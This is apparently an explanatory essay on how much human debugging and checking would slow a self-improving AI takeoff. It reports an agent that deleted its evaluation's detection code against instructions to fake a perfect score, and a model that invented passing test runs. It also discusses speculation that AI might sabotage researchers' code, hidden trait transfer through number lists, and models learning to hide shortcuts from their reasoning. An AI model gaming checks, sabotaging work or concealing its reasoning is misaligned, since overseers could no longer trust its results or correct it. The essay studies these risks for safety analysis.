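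An external checker helps catch errors that the copies share because its own mistakes come from a different source. In the voting example, a reliable test of the repair would catch even the 6% of errors that every copy misses. It could also confirm a correct answer that only one of the 1,000 copies gave.

The pattern has exceptions. MAKER had no outside check on each move, and succeeded because its errors were nearly independent. In Anthropic's own tests, its 2025 research feature, in which a lead agent sends others to search for information, did over 90% better than a single agent. According to t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv*, the gain came mainly from using more computing power, and the system suited tasks with independent parts. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and people still had to look for errors that automatic grading missed.

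Part of the success may therefore come from how easily the work divides, rather than from the checker. In another Anthropic experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 software projects, reviewed each other's findings and submitted them to a separate agent for a final decision. They found 266 flaws, while agents that worked alone found 21. The difference overstates the benefit of cooperation, because the group used about four times as many tokens and could look in more places. In the code that both searched, the group and the lone agents found similar numbers of flaws per token. The group also missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the lone agents found, so copies of one model can find different flaws when they search differently.

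A checker isn't enough by itself either. The early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed even though the agents were writing in Lean. A checker can also be faulty. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a short, invalid proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Anthropic had run two independent checkers on its own proof, which was sensible because programs with different code are less likely to share a bug.

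Even a perfect checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, not that the statement matches the intended problem. This was a small problem for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement fits on one line and Lean's main library already contained a version to compare it with. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of part of the Yang–Mills problem, a famous question about the mathematics behind particle physics. Its statement is much harder to get right. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked whether the Lean version matched the real problem. Fifteen days after the announcement, they confirmed that it did, without claiming to understand the whole of the 1,147-page written proof.

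## Where people still step in when AI improves AI

The physicists had to check the Yang–Mills statement only once, after the AI had finished, but a self-improving system produces something new to check in every round. How much checking slows the system depends on whether each round has to wait for a person.

### Three kinds of loop

In an *approval loop*, the AI proposes a change, and nothing happens until a person accepts it. In a *supervised loop*, the AI works on its own while people check some of what it does and can stop or correct it. In an *unattended loop*, people set up the process, and the AI proposes, tests and keeps changes without waiting for anyone.

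Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 changes to its code each day, and a person needs 15 minutes to judge each one. An approval loop then takes 250 hours of reviewing a day, or about 31 full-time reviewers. If the AI becomes ten times as fast, it needs ten times as many reviewers. In a supervised loop where people check 2% of the changes, one reviewer can do the day's work in five hours. This kind of supervision is better at catching repeated mistakes than isolated ones. The reviewer will miss a single bad change 98% of the time, but if the AI makes the same mistake in 100 changes, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them is in the sample, where a competent reviewer may recognise it.

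EURISKO ran in a supervised loop, since Lenat regularly reviewed its output. AI companies now use a mixture of loop types, and the same project can have an approval loop for code and a supervised loop for experiments.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program in an unattended loop. The agent is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for an AI that changes its code only after proving the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

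The language model inside the agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout. Only the program around it changed, which gives the model its tools and organises its work. At the start there were two tools. One ran commands, and the other could view a file or overwrite the whole of it. Each round then went as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
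2. The parent studies the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents attempt another 140.
5. The system adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise it discards the agent.

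After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of its test tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had given itself a more precise editing tool and a way to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. The changes also helped when the agent ran on other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%.

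Newer models have since come close to the highest possible score on SWE-bench, so these results are no longer a good measure of what AI can do, but they still show how an unattended loop copes with failure. When a change left an agent unable to edit code, the system discarded that agent and carried on with the others, without having to find out what had gone wrong. In a comparison without the archive, where each agent had to build on the latest working version, one poor change made later improvements harder. The archive also let the system keep agents that looked worse at first, including two ancestors of the best agent that scored lower than their parents.

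Nobody needed to step in for breakdowns of this kind. But Zhang and colleagues had written the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the agent could not edit them. The researchers also assumed that an agent that scores better on coding tests is better at improving itself. Later systems relax both the restriction and the assumption. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure based on all of an agent's descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes other systems, including Hyperagents, that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. That ability gives a system more to improve, but also more ways to interfere with its own checks.

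The original system did interfere with a check when Zhang and colleagues gave it a different task. Given a long record of earlier work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out an imaginary test run instead of running the tests. In one log it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none. Zhang and colleagues set the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix this. To measure success, they made the agent's program record special markers whenever the model really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool.

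Over 150 rounds, one line of agents reached a score of 1.67 out of 2 by honest means, such as removing made-up results from the text. Another reached a perfect 2 after two changes. It had deleted the code that recorded the markers, against its instructions, so the detector had nothing to find even though the model's fault was still there.

The loop failed at checking the repair, and it was unlikely to correct the mistake by itself, because it tended to select parents with high scores and this agent had the highest score possible. Zhang and colleagues had to notice the trick themselves. They had hidden the detector's code from the agent, and they found that such tricks were more common when the code was visible. The case resembles EURISKO's rule H59, which also earned its score without doing anything useful. Lenat's remedy was to put the scoring where the system could not change it. That would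 have helped here too, because the agent could edit the code that produced the evidence.

### When a model trains on its own output

The Darwin Gödel Machine did not modify its language model. An AI that builds its successor also has to train a model, and it may generate much of the training data itself.

One danger is that rare knowledge can disappear when a model writes the training text for its successor. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 in a collection of human writing is about an unusual subject, and a model has learned the collection perfectly. If it writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none will be about that subject. In that case, the successor learns nothing about the subject and can't teach it to the next model. Common subjects survive, so each generation may still write fluently while losing more knowledge.

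Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on the first one's output, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared early, and the later models produced repetitive nonsense. The damage was much smaller when each generation also trained on a tenth of the original data. Model collapse is therefore mainly a danger for developers who discard the human text, which few would do.

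A laboratory can also avoid collapse by training only on a model's better answers, but then something has to decide which answers are better. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model when its answer to a mathematical problem matched the majority of its own attempts. At first it improved about as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, but with longer training it increasingly gave answers that were consistent but wrong. In the earlier voting example, copies let through the errors they shared, and training on the majority's answer also rewards those errors.

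*Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the model's judgment with an external checker. The model invented programming exercises and tried to solve them, and a program ran the code to check which answers were right. The model improved at programming and mathematics without any exercises written by people.

When self-training goes wrong, noticing the failure is the hard step, because the training program doesn't crash and a model that grades itself may earn more and more reward as its answers get worse. An automated test on problems with known answers would reveal the decline at once. People are needed only where no such test exists or nobody has thought of one.

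### Debugging at Anthropic

Anthropic describes most progress in AI as a kind of debugging, in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Its essay on AI that builds itself contains the most detailed public account of how much of this work AI now does.

The training crash that people noticed and Claude fixed in about two hours belongs to the company's most open-ended category of work. Claude succeeded at 76% of such tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another instance of Claude judges whether Claude did each task without needing correction, so errors that the two share could make these success rates too high. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have taken four years to do this.

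Claude now helps notice bugs too, as an automated reviewer that reads each proposed change to Anthropic's code before it takes effect. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. That is a real gain, since Anthropic's own engineers had missed all of those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed the other two-thirds.

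The reviewer may also do worse on new code. Anthropic credits its engineers with writing the code in that test, but Claude now writes most of the company's code, and a reviewer may miss more mistakes when the same model wrote the code. Software tests may not catch those mistakes either. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, reports that people in AI research increasingly have AI write the tests as well as check the code.

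People at Anthropic still review code, and their review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Faster agents make the queue for approval longer unless people read less of each change or let an automatic reviewer decide.

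### The wrong turns of 129 researchers' sessions

Finding the cause of a fault involves many small decisions about what to try next. Anthropic tested whether its models make these decisions better than its researchers do. It used 129 sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, Anthropic picked a moment when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate instance of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step.

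Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

The researchers' choices in these sessions were poor by design, as Anthropic acknowledges. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose all research consisted of these two kinds of moment, and that researchers took a wrong turn in a fraction *q* of them. Mythos Preview would then win

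0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

of the time, which is more than half only if *q* is above 68%. Researchers surely do better than that. The 20% figure also makes it unlikely that the judge simply preferred suggestions from AI.

The test measures the ability to diagnose what went wrong in an investigation, but not the ability to notice that something has, because Anthropic used hindsight to pick out the moments when an investigation had gone off course. A researcher who recognized such a moment would benefit from asking Claude for a second opinion, but would probably already be changing course.

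### A method that did not carry over

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had carried out a whole research project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in around a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 worth of computing power. They designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. People still had the important jobs of choosing the problem and writing the scoring rules, but they took almost no part in the work in between.

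But the result did not clearly hold for models of the size that Anthropic uses in its products. The agents had found and fixed enough problems to get a nearly perfect score, but the checking was inadequate, because a high score in the experiment did not show that the method worked elsewhere. People were partly responsible, since they wrote scoring rules that did not test for this.

When the score measures exactly what people want, agents do much better. Anthropic tests each new model by having it make some training code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The test gives the agent external checks on both speed and correctness, so a person hardly needs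 to judge the result.

### METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much faster the whole company is moving, which success on individual projects does not show. METR looked at Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. According to the findings that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess, which Rodriguez gives in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

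Most of this speedup came from AI assisting people rather than working alone, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. So research has sped up even though it still needs people. But twice the old rate is far from a fast takeoff. METR also measured the pace of progress rather than particular failures, so its findings do not show which debugging steps held the agents back.

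Staff think the effect on their own work is much larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those with access to the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Both figures could be right. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and had no effect on the rest, the work overall would go about twice as fast. The other 45% might include waiting for experiments, reviewing code and deciding what to do.

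But such ratings are unreliable. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that a staff survey offered little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Kwa, a METR researcher, instead estimated productivity from the eightfold rise in code. He concluded that coding agents alone had plausibly more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

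METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more data. Outsiders cannot check its reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster.

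People can also be slow to notice that the process is speeding up. In August, Anthropic reported that its models had not reached the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

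METR's *Notes* describe a study from March 2026 that gives more direct evidence about the checking step. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing code changes that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench tasks. If an agent stops when the tests pass, a person has to do the rest of the checking.

### Original research

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most tests of AI as a researcher use narrow tasks with easily verified results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers.

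The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, and the papers' own authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, so they must have dealt with whatever broke along the way, but the authors rejected both results. The agents could notice, diagnose and repair faults in their code, but could not tell that the finished research wasn't good enough. In a self-improvement loop, the next round might have built on that research. The study covers only two papers, and researchers may be hard on someone else's answer to their own question, though they are also the people most likely to see what is wrong with it.

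### How fast the human share is falling

The human share of the work is shrinking quickly. Anthropic reports that for a year its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often, even on the most open-ended tasks. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that AI could plausibly do nearly all of the company's research by the end of 2027.

Such extrapolations treat all the work as equally hard to automate, but the last few per cent may take most of the effort, as with self-driving cars. In a first attempt to assess the parts separately, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each on a scale from 0 to 5.

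Anthropic says people still have better judgment than AI about what to work on, whether to believe a result, and when to abandon an approach. Deciding whether to believe a result is a form of checking, and agents made checking mistakes in both the Darwin Gödel Machine and the study by Kirgis and colleagues. Agents have improved much faster at finding the cause of a known fault and repairing it. Anthropic thinks AI may acquire good judgment in time, as it has other abilities it once lacked. The rise from 51% to 64% on researchers' wrong turns is some evidence for that.

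If people do only noticing and checking, they will have less practice at everything else. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks for reasons they don't understand, and added, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

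## Whether a self-improving system would keep its original aims

A breakdown gets in the way of almost any aim, so an AI has a reason to repair it. It may have no reason to correct drift, which changes the aim itself. Suppose an AI is meant to build a successor that writes correct programs, and the successor instead aims to write programs that pass tests. The successor would score well, and its logs would show no errors. If somebody explained the difference, it might understand and still have no reason to adopt the intended aim, because doing so would make it worse at passing tests.

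Being good at debugging doesn't help an AI notice that its aims have drifted, because it can only look for faults by some standard, and after drift that standard may itself be wrong. AI could therefore learn to repair all its own breakdowns while people still had to notice drift. In that case, a fast takeoff could still happen without human debugging, but the AI would not keep its original aims.

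Even a small risk in each generation adds up. If each new generation has a 2% chance of an unnoticed change in its aims, and nothing later corrects these changes, the chance that the original aims survive 50 generations is about 36%. But an AI that still has the original aims has a strong reason to examine its successor before handing over, because a successor with different aims would not serve the original ones. The best chance to catch drift is therefore before the handover, and much depends on whether the AI can detect that its successor's aims have changed.

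### Scores that rise while results get worse

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, give a simple mathematical example in which every update passes an accurate test and every update makes the system worse. The test has a time limit. The first version of the system solves every task correctly, but too slowly to get any marks. Each update makes the system fast on one more task and makes it fail another task completely. With ten tasks, the results are:

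| Version | Fast and correct | Slow but correct | Wrong | Test score | Tasks really solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| After 3 updates | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After 5 updates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The system doesn't cheat, and the test measures what it is meant to measure. The system loses ability here rather than changing its aims, but a change of aims could go unnoticed in the same way. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss at once. A program could do that without a person, but only if somebody had already realised that the time limit was the problem.

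Moser and colleagues also prove that no automatic reviewer can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. A program could run the reviewer on itself, then do its job badly if the reviewer would accept it and well if the reviewer would reject it, so either decision would be a mistake. Hiding the reviewer's code makes such a program harder to write, but the theorem still holds, even if the reviewer's decisions are also somewhat random.

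The theorem does not cover a reviewer who consults a person, because it applies only to procedures that a computer can carry out. This only weakly supports the engineer on LessWrong, because it leaves open whether people would do better, and a program that could predict a human reviewer could exploit that reviewer too. The theorem is also about the worst case, so it allows for automatic reviewers that are right nearly all the time.

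### The Gödel machine

One way to prevent drift would be to require proof, as the Gödel machine does. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) wanted the design to remove the need for human effort in self-improvement.

A Gödel machine starts with a program that has two parts, one that acts in the world and one that searches for proofs. The machine also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what is known about its surroundings, and its utility function, which is a formula for how well it is doing. The search part tries out possible replacements for the program, together with possible proofs. The machine switches to a replacement only after proving that switching now gives a higher expected utility than keeping the current program.

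If the machine leaves its program alone, it can still find a better replacement later. A proof that switching now is better therefore also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile, so the machine doesn't get stuck with a change that looks good only in the short run.

The machine can rewrite any part of itself, including its utility function, but it can adopt a new utility function only if it proves that doing so is better according to the old one. This rule directly addresses the risk that the machine will drift from its original aims.

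The machine can still go wrong if the formula doesn't express what people wanted. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine that gets the most reward by repeating one pleasurable action forever, as fast as possible. Such a machine might delete most of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs, and so become useless to its makers while still keeping its original aim.

The proofs are also only as reliable as their axioms. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a machine has to start with arbitrary assumptions about how likely different environments are. A proof about the outside world is therefore no more reliable than an ordinary statistical estimate.

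Finally, the machine has to ignore every improvement that it can't prove. Moser and colleagues show that any system of this type misses infinitely many real improvements. People improve AI models all the time without proving anything, by trying a change and measuring the result, so this limit matters more than Schmidhuber thought when he argued that people can't do much either if no proof exists. Practical systems therefore rely on tests. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues describe in their paper on introspection, even the evaluators change along with the agents. Tests make faster progress possible, but they don't protect against drift as proofs do. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, faked the evidence that it had repaired a fault.

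### Why an agent has trouble trusting its successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that build very similar agents with the same goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Even an agent that acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal has trouble approving a successor with the same axioms and the same rule.

1. The successor will be smarter, so the agent can't predict and check each of its actions.
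2. The agent therefore needs a general guarantee that if the successor proves an action serves the goal, the action really does.
3. Since the successor has the same axioms, this amounts to a guarantee that whatever the agent's own axioms prove is true.
4. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that no consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove this about itself.
5. So the agent can't approve the successor, even if the successor is in fact perfectly reliable.

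Löb's theorem implies that an agent that fully trusted its own proofs could prove any claim *X*, even a false one such as 0 = 1. Let *L* be the sentence "If *L* is provable, then *X* is true." If *L* is provable, then so is *X*, because the axioms prove both *L* and that *L* is provable, and *X* follows from these two. The agent can follow this reasoning itself. If it also accepts that everything provable is true, it can conclude that if *L* is provable, *X* is true. This conclusion is *L* itself, so the agent has proved *L*. *L* is therefore provable, and the agent can conclude that *X* is true.

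The agent could safely approve a successor with weaker axioms, since it could use its own stronger axioms to show that the weaker ones are reliable. But each generation would then be worse at mathematics than the last, and eventually the axioms could not be weakened any further. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to let an endless chain of agents approve one another without growing weaker, but nobody would want to build these designs. In one, the agents believe that the standard axioms of set theory contradict themselves.

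Another response was to let the successor think but not act. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, shows that this makes the problem much easier, because the first agent then needs to trust only the successor's reasoning about particular actions. The drawback is that the older, slower agent must approve the successor's actions, taking the place of the human reviewer.

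### Trust without proof

Later researchers tried to replace proof with probability. In a paper summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares wrote that real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on formal proofs to guide their behaviour. They studied proofs because these were the best available formal model of reasoning about something smarter than oneself.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, described a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it thinks for longer. It trusts its own future opinions in roughly this sense:

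P_now(*X*, given that P_later(*X*) > *p*) ≳ *p*

In words, if the reasoner learns that it will later think *X* is more than 90% likely, it now considers *X* at least about 90% likely. This can't hold exactly. Let *X* be the statement "I will later think *X* is less than 90% likely." If the reasoner learns for certain that it will later give *X* a probability above 90%, it knows that *X* is false. The result avoids this paradox by making the reasoner's information about its future probabilities slightly imprecise.

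This was progress because the reasoner can trust a later version of itself that has thought for longer and knows more. But *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, lists serious limits: the method uses computing power inefficiently, its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it forms beliefs but doesn't make decisions. An agent also needs to know how its successor will act on its beliefs, because two agents can agree on every fact and still pursue different aims.

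In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) extended the work to agents that make decisions. Their agents use updateless decision theory, so they choose the action they would have committed to before they knew what situation they would face. Under certain strong assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, so it has no motive to abandon its aims. One assumption is that each modification can change only what the agent does in one situation. Another is that the agent knows how good its best future choice will be before it knows what that choice is, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They call their results sketches and say such theorems are still far from yielding practical advice.

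Logicians have also kept working on the original problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about itself, and proposes two logics that avoid this.

None of this would slow a takeoff by itself. People can't prove that their own reasoning is sound either, and AI companies release new models without proof that the models can be trusted. An AI could release its successor the same way. The theory shows that it would be hard to move fast and also be certain that the aims will last. It mainly covers changes that an agent chooses to make, but a trained model can also acquire a new aim by accident during training.

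### Salib's argument that AI would not want to improve itself

An AI that understood this danger might decide not to build a successor. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, law professor Salib (2024) argues that the usual reasons for people to fear a more capable AI are also reasons for an AI to fear one. He says words like "fear" can be read as metaphors, since the argument only requires AI systems to act as if they had goals.

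Salib argues that an AI may not be able to simply give its successor the same goal, because people can copy only the objective function, the formula that determines what training rewards, and a trained AI may have learned to pursue something else. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce during training, so the AI learned to collect every key it saw. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys it could before opening the last chest.

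Aims could also change from one generation to the next. Suppose training rewards an AI for making paper clips, and the AI comes to value bending metal into paper-clip shapes. It trains a more capable successor with the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting paper clips is faster and comes to value casting. The successor scores higher on the objective function, but the first AI would see it as a dangerous failure because it will use up metal that could have been bent.

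Whether an AI would stop depends on three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and making sure a successor shares its aims. Salib thinks recognising the risk is the easiest and would come first, since most people can understand the danger but very few can do leading AI research. Making sure a successor shares the AI's aims is the hardest, and nobody has managed it. Salib therefore predicts that progress will plateau for a time at about human level, "at least if AIs have their way". This would mean a slow takeoff even if AI could repair every breakdown itself.

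One good reply is that an AI can make exact copies of itself, which would have identical aims. Salib answers that the aims may refer to the AI itself. If an AI's aim is to bend as much metal as it personally can, its copy has the same aim for itself, and the two are rivals. That is possible, but an aim such as "make this program faster" doesn't depend on which instance does the work. Another good reply is that the AI could run on faster hardware without any retraining. Salib accepts that this is less risky, but says that the AI would have to do a lot of work in the outside world, such as building a chip factory, which people might notice. This answer is weaker now because companies are already building the hardware.

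Salib's argument concerns AI systems that decide for themselves whether to improve, and Salib accepts that people could push AI beyond human level anyway. At present, companies decide to train the next model and assign the work to AI. Current models can explain the risks of advanced AI, but recognising those risks has not stopped them from doing a growing share of this research. They may lack lasting aims of the kind Salib has in mind, or they may have such aims and not act on them.

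Even an AI with firm aims might not refuse to help build its successor. Salib notes that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. An AI that expects to be replaced anyway would have more influence over the next model by helping to build it than by refusing. Salib suggests that AI systems might instead obstruct human research, for example by adding bugs to the researchers' code. If so, people would have more debugging to do, and copies of the AI would have a reason not to help them.

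Salib may still be right about some future systems, but the argument applies only to an AI that can recognise when a successor's aims might differ from its own. An AI that is bad at noticing such differences would see no reason to stop improving itself, even though stopping would matter most in that case.

### A trait that passes through lists of numbers

A model can pass a preference on to another model in a way that is hard to notice. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format, and trained a fresh copy of the same original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the training data never mentioned animals.

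A model can pass on harmful traits in the same way. The researchers took lists of numbers from a model that had learned to give malicious answers, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of a set of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for models trained on numbers from harmless models.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins. This fits a mathematical result in the paper. If two models start from the same parameters, a small training step to make one imitate the other's output also moves it closer to the other model in general, whatever the output is about. The numbers seem to carry a pattern that affects only models with nearly the same parameters as the one that produced them.

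This makes it harder for copies of a model to check each other's work. If a laboratory asked one instance to write training data and another to look for anything suspicious in it, the second would find only numbers. When Cloud and colleagues asked language models to look for the hidden traits in the data, the models could not detect them reliably. A reviewer from another company would not necessarily do better, because the data contains nothing a reader would recognise. Testing the model after training and comparing its behaviour with that of an earlier version would be more useful. Using a model of a different origin to write the data should also help, since the trait would then be much less likely to pass on.

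The same process can preserve good aims as well as bad ones, because it makes the new model more like the old one. But once one generation has drifted, the next can inherit the change through data that look clean. Both would then share the fault, so comparing them would not reveal it, as with other correlated errors. The finding applies most directly to new versions of an existing model. A company that trains a new model from scratch usually starts from different parameters, which should weaken the effect.

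### How a training mistake could hide drift

Drift could also begin with an ordinary mistake in training. Suppose a laboratory penalises a model for taking shortcuts, which get a good score without doing the task properly, but a bug also applies the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Before the penalty, the model takes 100 shortcuts in a set of tasks and mentions 90 of them in its reasoning. Afterwards it takes 60 and mentions 30, so the number of unmentioned shortcuts rises from 10 to 30.

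Anyone who judged the training by the model's reasoning would think shortcuts had fallen by two-thirds, when they had fallen by only 40%. The model would have partly learned to take shortcuts without writing about them.

This would weaken one advantage of a second instance, which is that it can read the first one's logs. A reviewer that relied on the written reasoning would miss one shortcut in ten before the penalty and half of them afterwards. Even a model from another company could miss them, because the reviewer would not need to share any of the first instance's faults to be misled. A reviewer could still catch a shortcut by comparing what the model did with what the task required, but that takes more work and a clear idea of what counts as doing the task properly.

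The cause in this example is a bug in the training setup, the kind a competent AI could find and fix, but only if someone first suspects there is a bug. An AI training its successor could make the same error, see the number of admitted shortcuts fall, and apply the penalty again in the next round.

A version of the AI from before the mistake could judge each new version by the original aims. But this would get harder as the new versions became more capable, because the old one could not predict in detail what a smarter successor would do. Human reviewers would have the same difficulty.

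## How much human debugging would slow a takeoff

Human debugging slows a takeoff only when other work has to wait for it. An engineer who fixes one experiment while a thousand others keep running causes almost no delay, but the same fix causes a long delay if the next model can't start training until it's done. AI companies have published little about how often each case occurs, so the inputs to the calculations below are illustrative.

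### The part of the cycle that waits

Suppose people have to do a fraction *h* of a research cycle, measured by the time each part took before AI helped, and AI does the rest *s* times as fast. The whole cycle then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Amdahl's law applies here too, with human work as the part that stays slow. If people do 10% of the cycle and AI does the rest 100 times as fast, the whole cycle runs about 9 times as fast. If people do only 1%, it runs about 50 times as fast. A cycle that used to take a year would take about 40 days in the first case and about a week in the second.

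| Share that needs people (illustrative) | Rest runs 10 times as fast | Rest runs 100 times as fast | Rest runs 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 |
| None | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Whether a given speed-up produces a fast takeoff depends on how much progress is needed. If getting from human-level AI to AI far beyond it would take ten years at the old pace, it would take 13 months at 9 times that pace and ten weeks at 50 times. Only the ten-week case is clearly a fast takeoff. But Ord warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up, with no explosion, would bring many of the same dangers, because each year would contain a decade's progress.

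A hundredfold speed-up for the automated part is not an absurd guess. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, says today's AI works at about 10 times human speed, and that an automated researcher working nights and weekends would do roughly 50 times as much work a week as a person. Using 50 instead of 100 in the formula gives overall speed-ups of 8.5 and 34.

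Debugging would be only part of *h*, since people also choose research projects and decide who gets computing power. Its share includes the time spent waiting for an engineer as well as the time spent on the repair. If a training run crashes at midnight and nobody notices until nine, a ten-minute repair comes after a nine-hour delay. A company could remove most of that delay by having engineers on duty all night, without improving its AI.

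### How long each round takes

Ord's main result concerns the most extreme kind of takeoff, in which capability passes every limit before some particular date. The reasoning goes like this:

1. AI improves in rounds, and each round adds a finite amount.
2. Finitely many finite gains add up to something finite, so to pass every limit by a certain date, AI has to complete infinitely many rounds before then.
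3. That is possible only if the rounds shrink toward zero fast enough. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4 and so on take two years in total. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, and their total grows without limit.
4. If every round contains a human step of fixed length, no round can be shorter than that step. Only finitely many rounds then fit before any date, so growth without limit is impossible.

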